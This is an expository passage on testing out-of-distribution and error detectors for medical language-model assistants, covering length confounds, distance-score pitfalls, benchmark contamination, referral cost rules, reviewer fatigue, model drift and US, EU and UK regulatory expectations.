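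Suppose a developer tests the eye clinic's detector on 100 past questions (80 short, 20 long) and 100 COVID-19 questions from another source (20 short, 80 long). A detector that flags long questions regardless of topic would have an AUROC of 0.80. If patients instead asked about COVID-19 through the clinic's website, with the same mix of short and long questions as in the past, its AUROC would fall to 0.50.

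### Shortcuts in published medical tests

A detector could use several shortcuts to do well on Gupta and colleagues' neuron-switching tests. One is the difference in style between MentaLLaMA's social-media posts and COVID-QA's expert questions. Length could be another. Each COVID-QA item combines a question with a passage from a scientific article, and the passages average about 6,000 tokens. If the prompts included the passages, token counts alone would have nearly separated the two groups. But LLaMA 2's context window is only 4,096 tokens, so the prompts may have contained just the questions.

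Gupta and colleagues found that question format affects their score even among in-domain questions. They switched off neurons in the middle layer of EYE-LLaMA and recorded how many it took to change each answer. About 41% of the 500 eye questions whose answers changed with at most 10 neurons off were multiple choice, compared with 10% of the 54 questions whose answers changed only when the limit rose to 50 neurons. Gupta and colleagues note that this may help explain why the method did better on MedMCQA than on COVID-QA.

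They removed the ophthalmology questions from MedMCQA before using it as OOD data. Those questions would also have made a good control, because they have the same format and source as the rest but a familiar subject. If the detector flagged them as often as the surgery questions, it would be responding to the format or the source.

Zhang and colleagues separated PubMedQA's research questions from PIQA's questions about everyday tasks almost perfectly, but a list of medical words would probably do almost as well. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a detector could pick out a COVID-19 question in an eye clinic, where the usual questions also contain medical words.

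### Comparing texts of similar length

Saghir measured how much of a detector's apparent success depends on text length in four tasks: detecting toxic conversations, attempts to bypass a model's safety rules (jailbreaks), hateful tweets and spam text messages. In each task, normal texts formed the reference set and the other class counted as OOD. None of the tasks was medical, and the main model, Qwen3-0.6B, was very small.

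To match lengths, Saghir sorted the texts into about ten bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of normal and OOD texts from each bin, skipping any bin that contained only normal or only OOD texts. In the earlier example, this would leave 20 short and 20 long questions in each group, and the length detector's AUROC would fall to 0.50. The table shows AUROC before and after matching for three scores that use the model's internal numbers.

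| Task | Average OOD length, relative to normal texts | Input-D²H | CED-1C | Input-TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 2.3 times | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.528 → 0.805 |
| Jailbreak | 3.3 times | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.300 → 0.533 |
| ToxicChat | 2.3 times | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.311 → 0.411 |
| HateSpeech | 1.0 times | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.395 → 0.415 |

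Input-D²H combines the spread of the tokens' hidden states with their largest shift between layers. It was the best of the three scores at detecting spam before texts were matched for length, but barely better than chance afterward. CED-1C, which compares distances to reference examples, kept most of its advantage on spam after matching. Input-TV, which measures how much a text's distance from the reference set fluctuates between layers, improved, so a difference in length can also hide a useful signal. Matching changed little on HateSpeech, where the classes had the same average length. Saghir adapted all three scores from methods with other inputs or settings, so the results do not show that the original methods fail.

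Matching texts by length also changes which texts the test covers. Saghir's main analysis kept only 30% of the spam data, or 59 texts per class, because few normal messages were as long as the spam. A filter can also legitimately use length if spam really is longer than ordinary messages. The matched result is most useful when the length difference comes from how researchers assembled the data and would not occur in practice, as is likely with COVID-QA passages and patients' questions.

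Another option is to keep all the texts and remove the effect of length statistically. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this for a classifier that used a model's hidden states to recognise claims with dubious research methods. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.81. The classifier reached 0.92 on subjects it had not trained on, and 0.79 after the researchers removed the direction in the hidden states that tracked length. The classifier had clearly learned more than length, although the correction removes only linear effects.

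Tests of error detection need the same check. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a score that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems. Its AUROC was 0.807, but fell to 0.474 after a correction for answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models, so it did help predict errors on those problems. On other kinds of questions, the AUROC for length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model. The reasoning score that Testoni and Calixto fitted to medical questions used similar signals, so it may need refitting for new kinds of questions as well as for new models.

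### Why a distance can rank the OOD class backward

After matching lengths, Saghir found that a distance-based detector could still rank texts in the wrong order. The detector used nine features describing how the hidden states changed from layer to layer, and computed each text's Mahalanobis distance from the normal texts. On new examples from HateSpeech, this distance had an AUROC of 0.444, meaning that the hateful tweet was rated more normal in about 56% of pairs of one hateful and one normal tweet. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644, so the features did contain information about the class.

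An average distance has two parts. Take a single feature x, a reference mean μ, and a group of texts with its own mean m and variance v. For each text,

x − μ = (x − m) + (m − μ)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − μ)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − μ) + (m − μ)²

Averaged over the group, the first term is v by definition. The middle term is zero, because deviations from a group's own mean cancel out. The last term is the same for every text. Therefore

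mean squared distance = (m − μ)² + v

The first part measures how far the group's centre is from the reference centre, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre. For several features, the same steps give

mean of (z − μ)ᵀ P (z − μ) = (m − μ)ᵀ P (m − μ) + tr(PC)

where z is a text's list of features, P is the inverse of the reference covariance matrix, C is the group's own covariance matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

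Suppose a feature x has mean 0 and variance 1 in the in-domain texts, so their mean squared distance from the reference centre at 0 is 0² + 1 = 1. In the OOD texts, x has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, which gives 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. The OOD texts are centred farther away, but they cluster so tightly that their mean squared distance is half as large. If both groups follow normal distributions, the distance has an AUROC of about 0.41. Ranking the texts by x, with higher values as more suspect, gives 0.67. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that the OOD texts tend to lie on the positive side, but the distance doesn't show which side a text is on.

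The same thing happened in Saghir's data. On HateSpeech, the OOD centre was farther away, which added 0.38 to the mean squared distance, but the tighter spread subtracted 2.08. On Spam, the OOD texts were farther away and more widely spread, and the distance ranked them correctly (0.742).

Saghir tested the role of spread by moving the OOD points towards or away from their own centre until their spread matched that of the normal points. This raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech but lowered it from 0.742 to 0.636 on Spam. On another set of toxic comments, the adjustment made the OOD group's mean squared distance larger than the normal group's, yet the AUROC rose only from 0.467 to 0.488. Correcting an average does not guarantee a correct ranking, because AUROC compares individual texts. The adjustment also can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing which texts are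 OOD.

The backward ranking appeared with more than one model and dataset. Five models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters gave similar results on the four tasks. With ordinary tweets as the reference set, ironic tweets also ranked backward, at 0.435 (95% interval 0.396 to 0.474). But in ten further evaluations, five results were clearly above chance, five were inconclusive and none was clearly backward, so the problem depends on which two groups are compared.

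In medicine, past questions could easily be more varied than the test questions. Patients write to the eye clinic in many styles, so their questions may spread widely, while exam questions that follow one pattern may form a tight cluster. This is one possible reason why the last-layer distance that Salimbeni and colleagues tested ranked MMLU's anatomy questions backward, with an AUROC of 0.31.

### Choosing the score on the test set

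A developer who sees an AUROC of 0.457 may be tempted to reverse the score and report 0.543. If A is the original AUROC, choosing the better direction afterwards always gives

0.5 + |A − 0.5|

which can never fall below chance. This measures whether the score separates the groups in either direction, but the clinic has to choose a direction before it sees the labels. Saghir also chose directions on separate labelled examples, which raised the average AUROC over the four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625. That is a fair procedure, but the detector then needs OOD examples in advance.

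Choosing a layer creates a similar problem. Suppose none of a model's 32 layers contains any useful signal, and a developer tests each on 50 in-domain and 50 OOD questions. By chance, each AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the layers varied independently, the best of the 32 would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real effect is smaller, but the best layer still needs to be tested on new questions. Gupta and colleagues chose their three layers based on earlier research, but they compared four rules for merging the p-values on the same OOD datasets they used for their main results. Those results come from the rule with the highest AUROC. The same rule was best or tied for best in every test, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

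When OOD cases are the positives, FPR95 is measured at the threshold that flags 95% of the OOD test questions. That threshold depends on which questions are in the test set, so a clinic should not expect the reported false-alarm rate in practice.

Holding back some of the OOD questions does not fully solve the problem. If a developer fits a detector to half of COVID-QA and tests it on the other half, the detector can succeed by recognising COVID-QA. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect on image classifiers. They fitted detectors to part of an OOD dataset and tested them on the rest, then repeated the test with detectors fitted only to other OOD datasets. Each table cell gives the AUROC from the first test, then the second.

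| What the developer fits to OOD images | ImageNet classifiers | CIFAR-100 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 → 0.891 | 0.808 → 0.808 |
| One constant | 0.899 → 0.894 | 0.823 → 0.808 |
| A linear score on all features | 0.989 → 0.917 | 0.945 → 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the linear score looked far better than the score that needed no fitting, but it did worse on OOD datasets that were not used to fit it. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not measurably inflate the results, so modest tuning can be safe.

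A detector loses less accuracy on a new OOD dataset if that dataset differs from the reference set in the same direction as the OOD datasets used to fit the detector. Let d be the distance between the average features of the reference set and the new dataset, in standard deviations, and let θ be the angle between the direction of this difference and the direction the detector learned. The separation along the learned direction is then d × cos θ. With d = 3 and θ = 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5, and for normal distributions the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.86. A detector fitted to examination questions could lose much of its accuracy in this way on questions about an unfamiliar topic written in a patient's own words.

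### Test questions in the pretraining data

The test questions may also have been in a model's pretraining data. MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA have been public for years, and COVID-QA dates from 2020, three years before LLaMA 2. If a model has memorised the in-domain questions but not the OOD ones, a likelihood score can separate the two groups through memorisation alone. If it has memorised the OOD questions instead, they may look in-domain. Memorisation also affects error detection. Memorised answers tend to be both correct and consistent, so a detector may appear to identify easy questions when it is identifying memorised ones.

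Researchers can look for signs of memorisation. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes tests on 2,576 multiple-choice questions from three medical benchmarks, in which the researchers withheld the answer options or had models reconstruct the question. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes a similar approach for medical training text, including clinical notes. The researchers gave a model the first part of a text and checked whether it reproduced the rest. A model may have seen a text even if it shows no sign of memorisation in such tests, so recent, unpublished questions from the clinic are safer.

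### Too few kinds of OOD question

Many experiments include only far OOD cases, which can make a poor detector look excellent. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, for example, Ju, Zhou and colleagues used eye photographs to test models that match images with written descriptions. The in-domain photographs showed either healthy eyes or diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes). CLIP is a general model, while FLAIR specialises in eyes. All figures are AUROCs with a standard confidence score.

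| Task | CLIP | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Telling healthy eyes from diabetic retinopathy | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Detecting glaucoma and macular degeneration as OOD | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Detecting photographs from a wide-field camera as OOD | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Detecting everyday photographs as OOD | 1.00 | 0.76 |

CLIP could not recognise the disease at all, but it rejected everyday photographs almost perfectly, so a test with only those photographs would have favoured it. More detailed written descriptions raised FLAIR's AUROC on the wide-field photographs from 0.42 to 0.88, but no method was best on every kind of OOD image.

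This weakness has been known in medical imaging for years. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that detectors did well on some kinds of OOD images but failed on those close to the training data. A detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) separated far-OOD images perfectly, but its average AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.90, with an FPR95 of 29%.

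Results on a single OOD dataset are therefore weak evidence, even if the dataset is near OOD. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that the choice of OOD data affected results more than the choice of method. They judged that some benchmarks were too easy to be informative and that others contained cases no detector could find. Newer benchmarks are broader. For example, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compares 24 methods on several kinds of shift in three areas of medical imaging.

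### Building a better test

The most useful medical guidance, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021), predates today's chatbots and is based on tabular measurements from intensive-care patients in Amsterdam. It recommends building OOD groups from patients a clinic might really encounter: those outside the study's age or other entry criteria, those receiving a different treatment, and those with a new or rare disease. If there are too few excluded patients, developers can leave a group out of the reference data used to train the detector.

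Zadorozhny and colleagues also checked whether the detectors rated patients as more unusual the further they were from discharge. They expected this pattern because the reference patients were on their last day in intensive care, and five of the six detectors showed it. They also suggest asking clinicians to inspect which measurements made a patient look unusual, since a detector can flag the right patient for an irrelevant reason.

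Their COVID-19 test shows why that inspection matters. The best detector achieved an AUROC above 0.90 on COVID-19 patients from the same intensive-care unit. But the hospital's public records cover 2003 to 2016. If the reference data came from those years, the detector could have responded to later changes in equipment or treatment. Patients admitted in 2020 without COVID-19 would have been a useful control.

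The eye clinic could set aside all its past questions about retinal disease, build the detector from the rest, and use the withheld questions as OOD cases. Both groups would come from the same website and similar patients. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes the same approach for images, with some disease classes left out of training. The clinic should repeat the test with several withheld topics and keep at least one out of all decisions about layers, features and thresholds.

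The clinic already knows about the topics it withholds, so it could also test on questions from the most recent six months, which might mention the newly approved eye drop, and on questions from another hospital. Eye questions from another hospital are a covariate shift, so the clinic must decide beforehand whether flagging them counts as a success or a false alarm.

Experts can also write near-OOD cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a classifier of mouth lesions on plausible dental complaints outside its classes, such as loose dentures. The tests excluded nonsense text because it is trivial to flag.

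The clinic needs all four combinations in the table below to separate the effect of subject from the effect of format. The usual test compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

| | Patient's own words | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | Reference set | Familiar subject, new format |
| COVID-19 | New subject, familiar format | New subject, new format |

If the detector flags multiple-choice questions about eyes more often than patients' questions about COVID-19, format affects it more than subject does. Changing one property at a time can reveal weaknesses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled the colour of foreign marks in 11,355 images and created copies with the colours swapped. Detectors usually found subtle marks more easily when the marks were similar in colour to the image region the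 model used for its diagnosis. The clinic could run a similar test on text by replacing only the drug's name in an ordinary question.

Before running the test, the clinic should write down whether a high or low score means "suspect", how it will set the threshold and what result would be good enough. It should report the AUROC with and without length matching, and the AUROC of word count alone. *The Illusion of Progress* used a similar length baseline for error detection.

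Researchers should also report confidence intervals. With 50 in-domain and 50 OOD questions, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.71 to 0.89. With 500 of each, it narrows to about 0.77 to 0.83. Length matching can leave very few cases. One of Saghir's jailbreak tests kept 18 texts per class, and its AUROC of 0.657 had an interval from 0.49 to 0.85. These calculations assume that the questions are independent. COVID-QA's questions come from only 147 articles, so its effective sample size is smaller than its number of questions, and researchers should resample whole articles to compute the interval.

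## From a detection score to patient safety

A good test can show that a detector separates COVID-19 questions from questions about eyes, but the clinic still has to decide which cases a nurse should review. That decision depends on how likely an answer is to harm a patient, how serious the harm would be, and how much work the review would take.

### When to refer a question

Let p be the probability that an answer contains an error that would harm the patient, H the cost of that harm and c the cost of a review. If the clinic releases the answer, the expected cost is p × H. If it refers the question to a nurse who catches every harmful error, the cost is c. Referral is therefore cheaper when

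p × H > c, or p > c / H

Suppose a clinic assigns a loss of 1 to a review and 50 to a harmful error. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Releasing an answer with a 3% chance of harm has an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss from a review. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.5, so the clinic does better to release the answer without review.

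This rule assumes that the nurse catches the error and that waiting for her does no harm. Suppose instead that she catches a share r of the harmful errors and that the delay costs d. Referral then costs c + d + (1 − r) × p × H, and the threshold becomes

p > (c + d) / (r × H)

With d = 0.5 and r = 0.75, the threshold for referral rises from 2% to 1.5/37.5 = 4%. An unreliable reviewer makes referral less worthwhile, so the clinic can't compensate for the reviewer's mistakes by referring more cases. For a patient with sudden loss of vision, d is so large that the assistant should send him to an emergency department at once.

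The rule needs calibrated probabilities because it compares p with a fixed number. If the detector assigns a 1% risk to a group of answers of which 3% are harmful, the clinic would release them at an average cost of 1.5 units each, although reviewing them would have cost 1 unit each. This can happen even if the detector ranks all the answers perfectly. Ranking is enough only when the nurse's time determines how many answers are reviewed. If she can review 50 questions a day and all harmful errors cost about the same, she should review the 50 with the highest scores.

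Checking whether scores near 2% are calibrated requires many graded answers. If a clinician finds harmful errors in 10 of 500 such answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 1% to 3.6%.

Most detectors don't estimate p, the chance that an answer is harmful. Even an error detector estimates only the chance that an answer is wrong. If 10% of answers are wrong and a fifth of those could hurt someone, p is 2% on average, but it is higher for questions about doses than for questions about how the eye works.

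Current models may also be too error-prone for such a strict threshold. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a test by Draelos and colleagues in which GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and versions of Claude and Gemini gave unsafe responses to 5–13% of 222 patient questions. These are older models, and an unsafe response does not always cause harm. But if an assistant's average risk were 5% and its detector could not separate safe answers from unsafe ones, the rule would send every question to the nurse. The detector saves work only if it can identify a large group of answers with a risk below 2%.

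### Severity and omissions

The simple rule gives every harmful error the same weight. If errors differ in severity, the clinic should multiply the probability of each kind by its weight, add the results, and refer the question if the total exceeds c.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured severity on realistic cases. The cases came from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care physicians asked specialists for advice, with details changed to protect patients' privacy. The benchmark has 100 cases and ten variants of each, which differ in details that should not affect the advice, for 1,100 tasks in total. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. A grading program built on Gemini models compared each AI system's advice with those ratings. The program agreed with physicians about as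 well as physicians agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78, where 0 is chance).

The 2026 revision covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing. Recommending nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model. A patient whose answer the clinic withholds is in the same position until somebody follows up, so the result matters for abstention. Doing nothing is probably less dangerous for the average chatbot question, because a physician had already judged these cases worth sending to a specialist.

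An average error rate can hide large differences in harm. The benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Suppose one assistant makes 10 mild errors in 100 answers, and another makes 2 mild errors and 3 severe ones. The second makes half as many errors, but its weighted harm is 74 instead of 10. A clinic should not use these weights as its own estimates of harm, because Wu and colleagues chose them for producing stable rankings of the models, not because a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one.

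*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from commission (recommending something harmful). The average omission scores of six models ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no commission score exceeded 0.61. A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and Claude Opus received the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is less convincing than the overall pattern.

Omissions are hard for most detectors to find. If the assistant recommends timolol without asking about asthma, the sampled answers may all agree, and a program that checks each claim against a source has no claim about asthma to check. For common topics, the clinic could instead list what an answer must contain and test for that.

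The omission figures probably overestimate the real danger somewhat. The grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might have arranged anyway. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the rates as the frequency of harm in practice.

### How many cases a low miss rate takes

Suppose the clinic tests its detector on n independent OOD questions and the detector flags them all. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of m at which that probability falls to 5%:

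(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If a detector misses none of 50 questions, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 questions if the detector misses none, 473 if it misses one and 628 if it misses two.

Collecting that many cases from real use is slow. If 1% of patients' questions are OOD, someone would have to read about 30,000 questions to find 300. Reading only the flagged questions would not work, because the OOD questions that the detector missed are all among the unflagged ones.

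Detectors also perform differently across specialties, so a hospital may want a separate upper limit on the miss rate for each. If it splits 300 OOD questions evenly across ten specialties and finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit for each specialty is 9.5%. To lower each limit to 1%, it would need about 3,000 questions, again with no misses. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, it would need about 5,300.

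The formula fails if the cases are not independent, for example when a developer rewords each question several times. In the NOHARM benchmark, the correlation between results on versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of versions per case and ρ is the correlation. With 11 versions per case, the 1,100 tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. If a detector missed nothing on a set like this, the limit would be roughly 2% to 3%, not the 0.3% given by 3/1,100.

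These limits also apply only to the kinds of OOD question tested, so a detector that passes a test on COVID-19 questions may still miss questions about the newly approved eye drop.

### Reviewers who tire or trust too much

The value of r in the cost rule depends on how many cases the nurse receives and how often her checks find a problem. When OOD questions are rare, most flags are false alarms. Doctors already override most drug-safety alerts in prescribing software, and a nurse who rarely finds a problem may start to approve flagged answers without reading them closely.

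A stricter threshold can make patients less safe if it gives the reviewer too many answers to check. Suppose a medical assistant makes 60 harmful errors in 1,000 answers, and a nurse reviews the answers that the detector flags. At one threshold, the detector flags 100 answers, including 40 of the errors, and the nurse catches 90% of those, or 36. At a stricter threshold, it flags 400 answers, including 50 of the errors. If the extra work lowers her catch rate to 60%, she catches only 30. These numbers are invented, but a clinic can measure its nurse's actual catch rate by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many she finds.

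Unflagged answers create the opposite problem, since a reader may take the missing flag to mean the answer is safe. Suppose a clinician who checks every answer catches 60 of 100 errors. The clinic then adds a detector that flags 40 of the 100 errors. She now catches 95% of the flagged errors but, reassured by the detector, only 30% of the other 60. In total she catches 38 + 18 = 56 errors, four fewer than before.

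Wu and colleagues argue that better models increase this danger, because people come to trust a system that is usually right, and an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. Their own experiment found a different failure, in which physicians often left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. The 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. When they used the assistant, they sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average.

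These physicians often relied on the model too little. The experiment had no detector, so it can't show how they would have responded to flags. It also scored written plans rather than patient outcomes. It does show that a clinic should not assume r = 1, even when the reviewer is a qualified physician with good advice on the screen.

### Detectors with the model's blind spots

Replacing the nurse with a second program avoids fatigue, but the program may make the same mistakes as the assistant. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful errors, only 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same errors. Scores based on the assistant's own confidence are especially prone to this problem because they tend to miss its consistent errors.

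Wu and colleagues tested this by having models revise medical advice. A model's revision scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when the original advice came from another company's model instead of its own, which suggests that different models make partly different errors. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some combinations did worse than the best model alone. The clinic should therefore prefer a strong reviewer from another developer and test the pair on errors the assistant has made.

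### Reference sets that go stale

A detector that worked at launch can become misleading even if its code stays the same. The table lists four changes at the eye clinic that can cause this.

| Change | Effect on an OOD detector | How the clinic could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients start asking about a new disease | More flags, if the score responds to the topic | Mark a sample of the new answers |
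| A guideline replaces the first-choice glaucoma drop | None, because the questions look the same | Have a clinician revise the answer key and retest the assistant |
| The supplier replaces the model | None, if the detector reads only the question | Rerun a fixed set of marked questions |
| The clinic adds recent questions to the reference set | Fewer flags on new topics | Check whether anyone has marked the answers on those topics |

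The guideline change is the most troubling because the question is still in-domain, but an answer that was right last year is now wrong. The last row shows the risk of a careless fix. If the clinic automatically adds every recent question to the reference set, the detector will soon treat COVID-19 questions as normal, whether or not the assistant answers them well.

Adding one sentence to the instructions can change how well a model performs. Pan and colleagues told 16 models that more than one option could be correct on MedQA questions, which normally have a single right answer. Median accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, but the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%. The new instruction also made the task harder, so the drop doesn't measure instability alone. Still, a developer who edits the assistant's instructions should not assume that the old error rate applies.

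Changes in how patients describe a problem can also affect a model's advice. In the NOHARM benchmark, all the models did worse when Wu and colleagues added variants that should not have affected the advice. However, they measured each model's worst score across the versions of a case, which tends to fall as the number of versions grows, even if the answers differ only because of random sampling.

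To notice such changes, the clinic has to keep marking a random sample of answers, including unflagged ones. A small sample gives only weak evidence of a change. If 2% of answers are harmful, a monthly sample of 100 contains two harmful answers on average. If the rate doubles, the average rises to four, but even at the old rate, about one month in seven would have four or more by chance. Over three months, the doubled rate would produce 12 harmful answers on average instead of 6, and the old rate would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time. By then the assistant would have been giving harmful advice at twice the normal rate for three months. A running test on the share of flagged questions can detect a change sooner, but only if the change affects the detector's scores.

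### What regulators ask for

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask makers to define what a device is for, monitor it in use and control changes to it. An OOD detector can be one way to meet these demands, but the regulators do not specifically require one.

In the US, some software that supports clinicians does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and need not rely primarily on it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The exemption covers advice to health professionals, so an assistant that advises patients on their treatment would not qualify. Like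 the cost rule, the exemption also assumes an attentive reviewer.

For software that does count as a device, FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of a product. As quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the draft warns that performance may degrade in use and recommends that makers have a plan for monitoring it. The recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft is marked as not for implementation. FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of a guidance agenda.

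A maker can also ask FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device then needs no further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. FDA's final guidance on these plans, from August 2025, is nonbinding too. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to specify and validate changes up front, then carry them out exactly as planned. That is difficult for a company that rents its model, because the supplier decides when the model changes. FDA slides on generative AI list this lack of control as a problem, along with the difficulty of defining an intended use when people can type anything.

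The FDA came closest to addressing OOD detection in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, it proposes ten elements for testing a device before sale. One is whether the device stays within its scope, and refusing too much also counts as a failure. Another covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to a clinician. Under these proposals, the eye clinic's assistant would have to handle the COVID-19 question properly, but its maker could use a topic filter or training instead of an OOD detector.

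Another question in the paper is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies prepare FDA submissions, strongly supports this trade because testing before sale covers only one version of a product. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The sample-size calculation gives some support to both sides. A maker may be unable to find 300 examples of each unusual topic before launch, but if it collects them afterwards, patients will be exposed to the detector's misses in the meantime.

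FDA also asked for advice on how large the samples should be. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments on the paper. MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. However, Innolitics describes UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as combining a language model for conversation with a fixed protocol, so whether any such device exists may depend on what counts as generative AI.

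In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to state a device's intended purpose and keep monitoring it after sale. The AI Act classes AI in many medical devices as high-risk. It requires makers to describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy, and to design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. These high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. An OOD detector could help a maker meet the Act's general robustness requirement, but the Act does not prescribe a method.

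The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) asks makers of medical software to define its function, patients, users and setting. For the eye clinic, the maker would state whether COVID-19 is within scope. Stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. The MHRA, FDA and Health Canada have also jointly published principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring models in use and managing the risks of retraining. Under their joint principles for change control plans, planned changes should stay within the device's original intended use.
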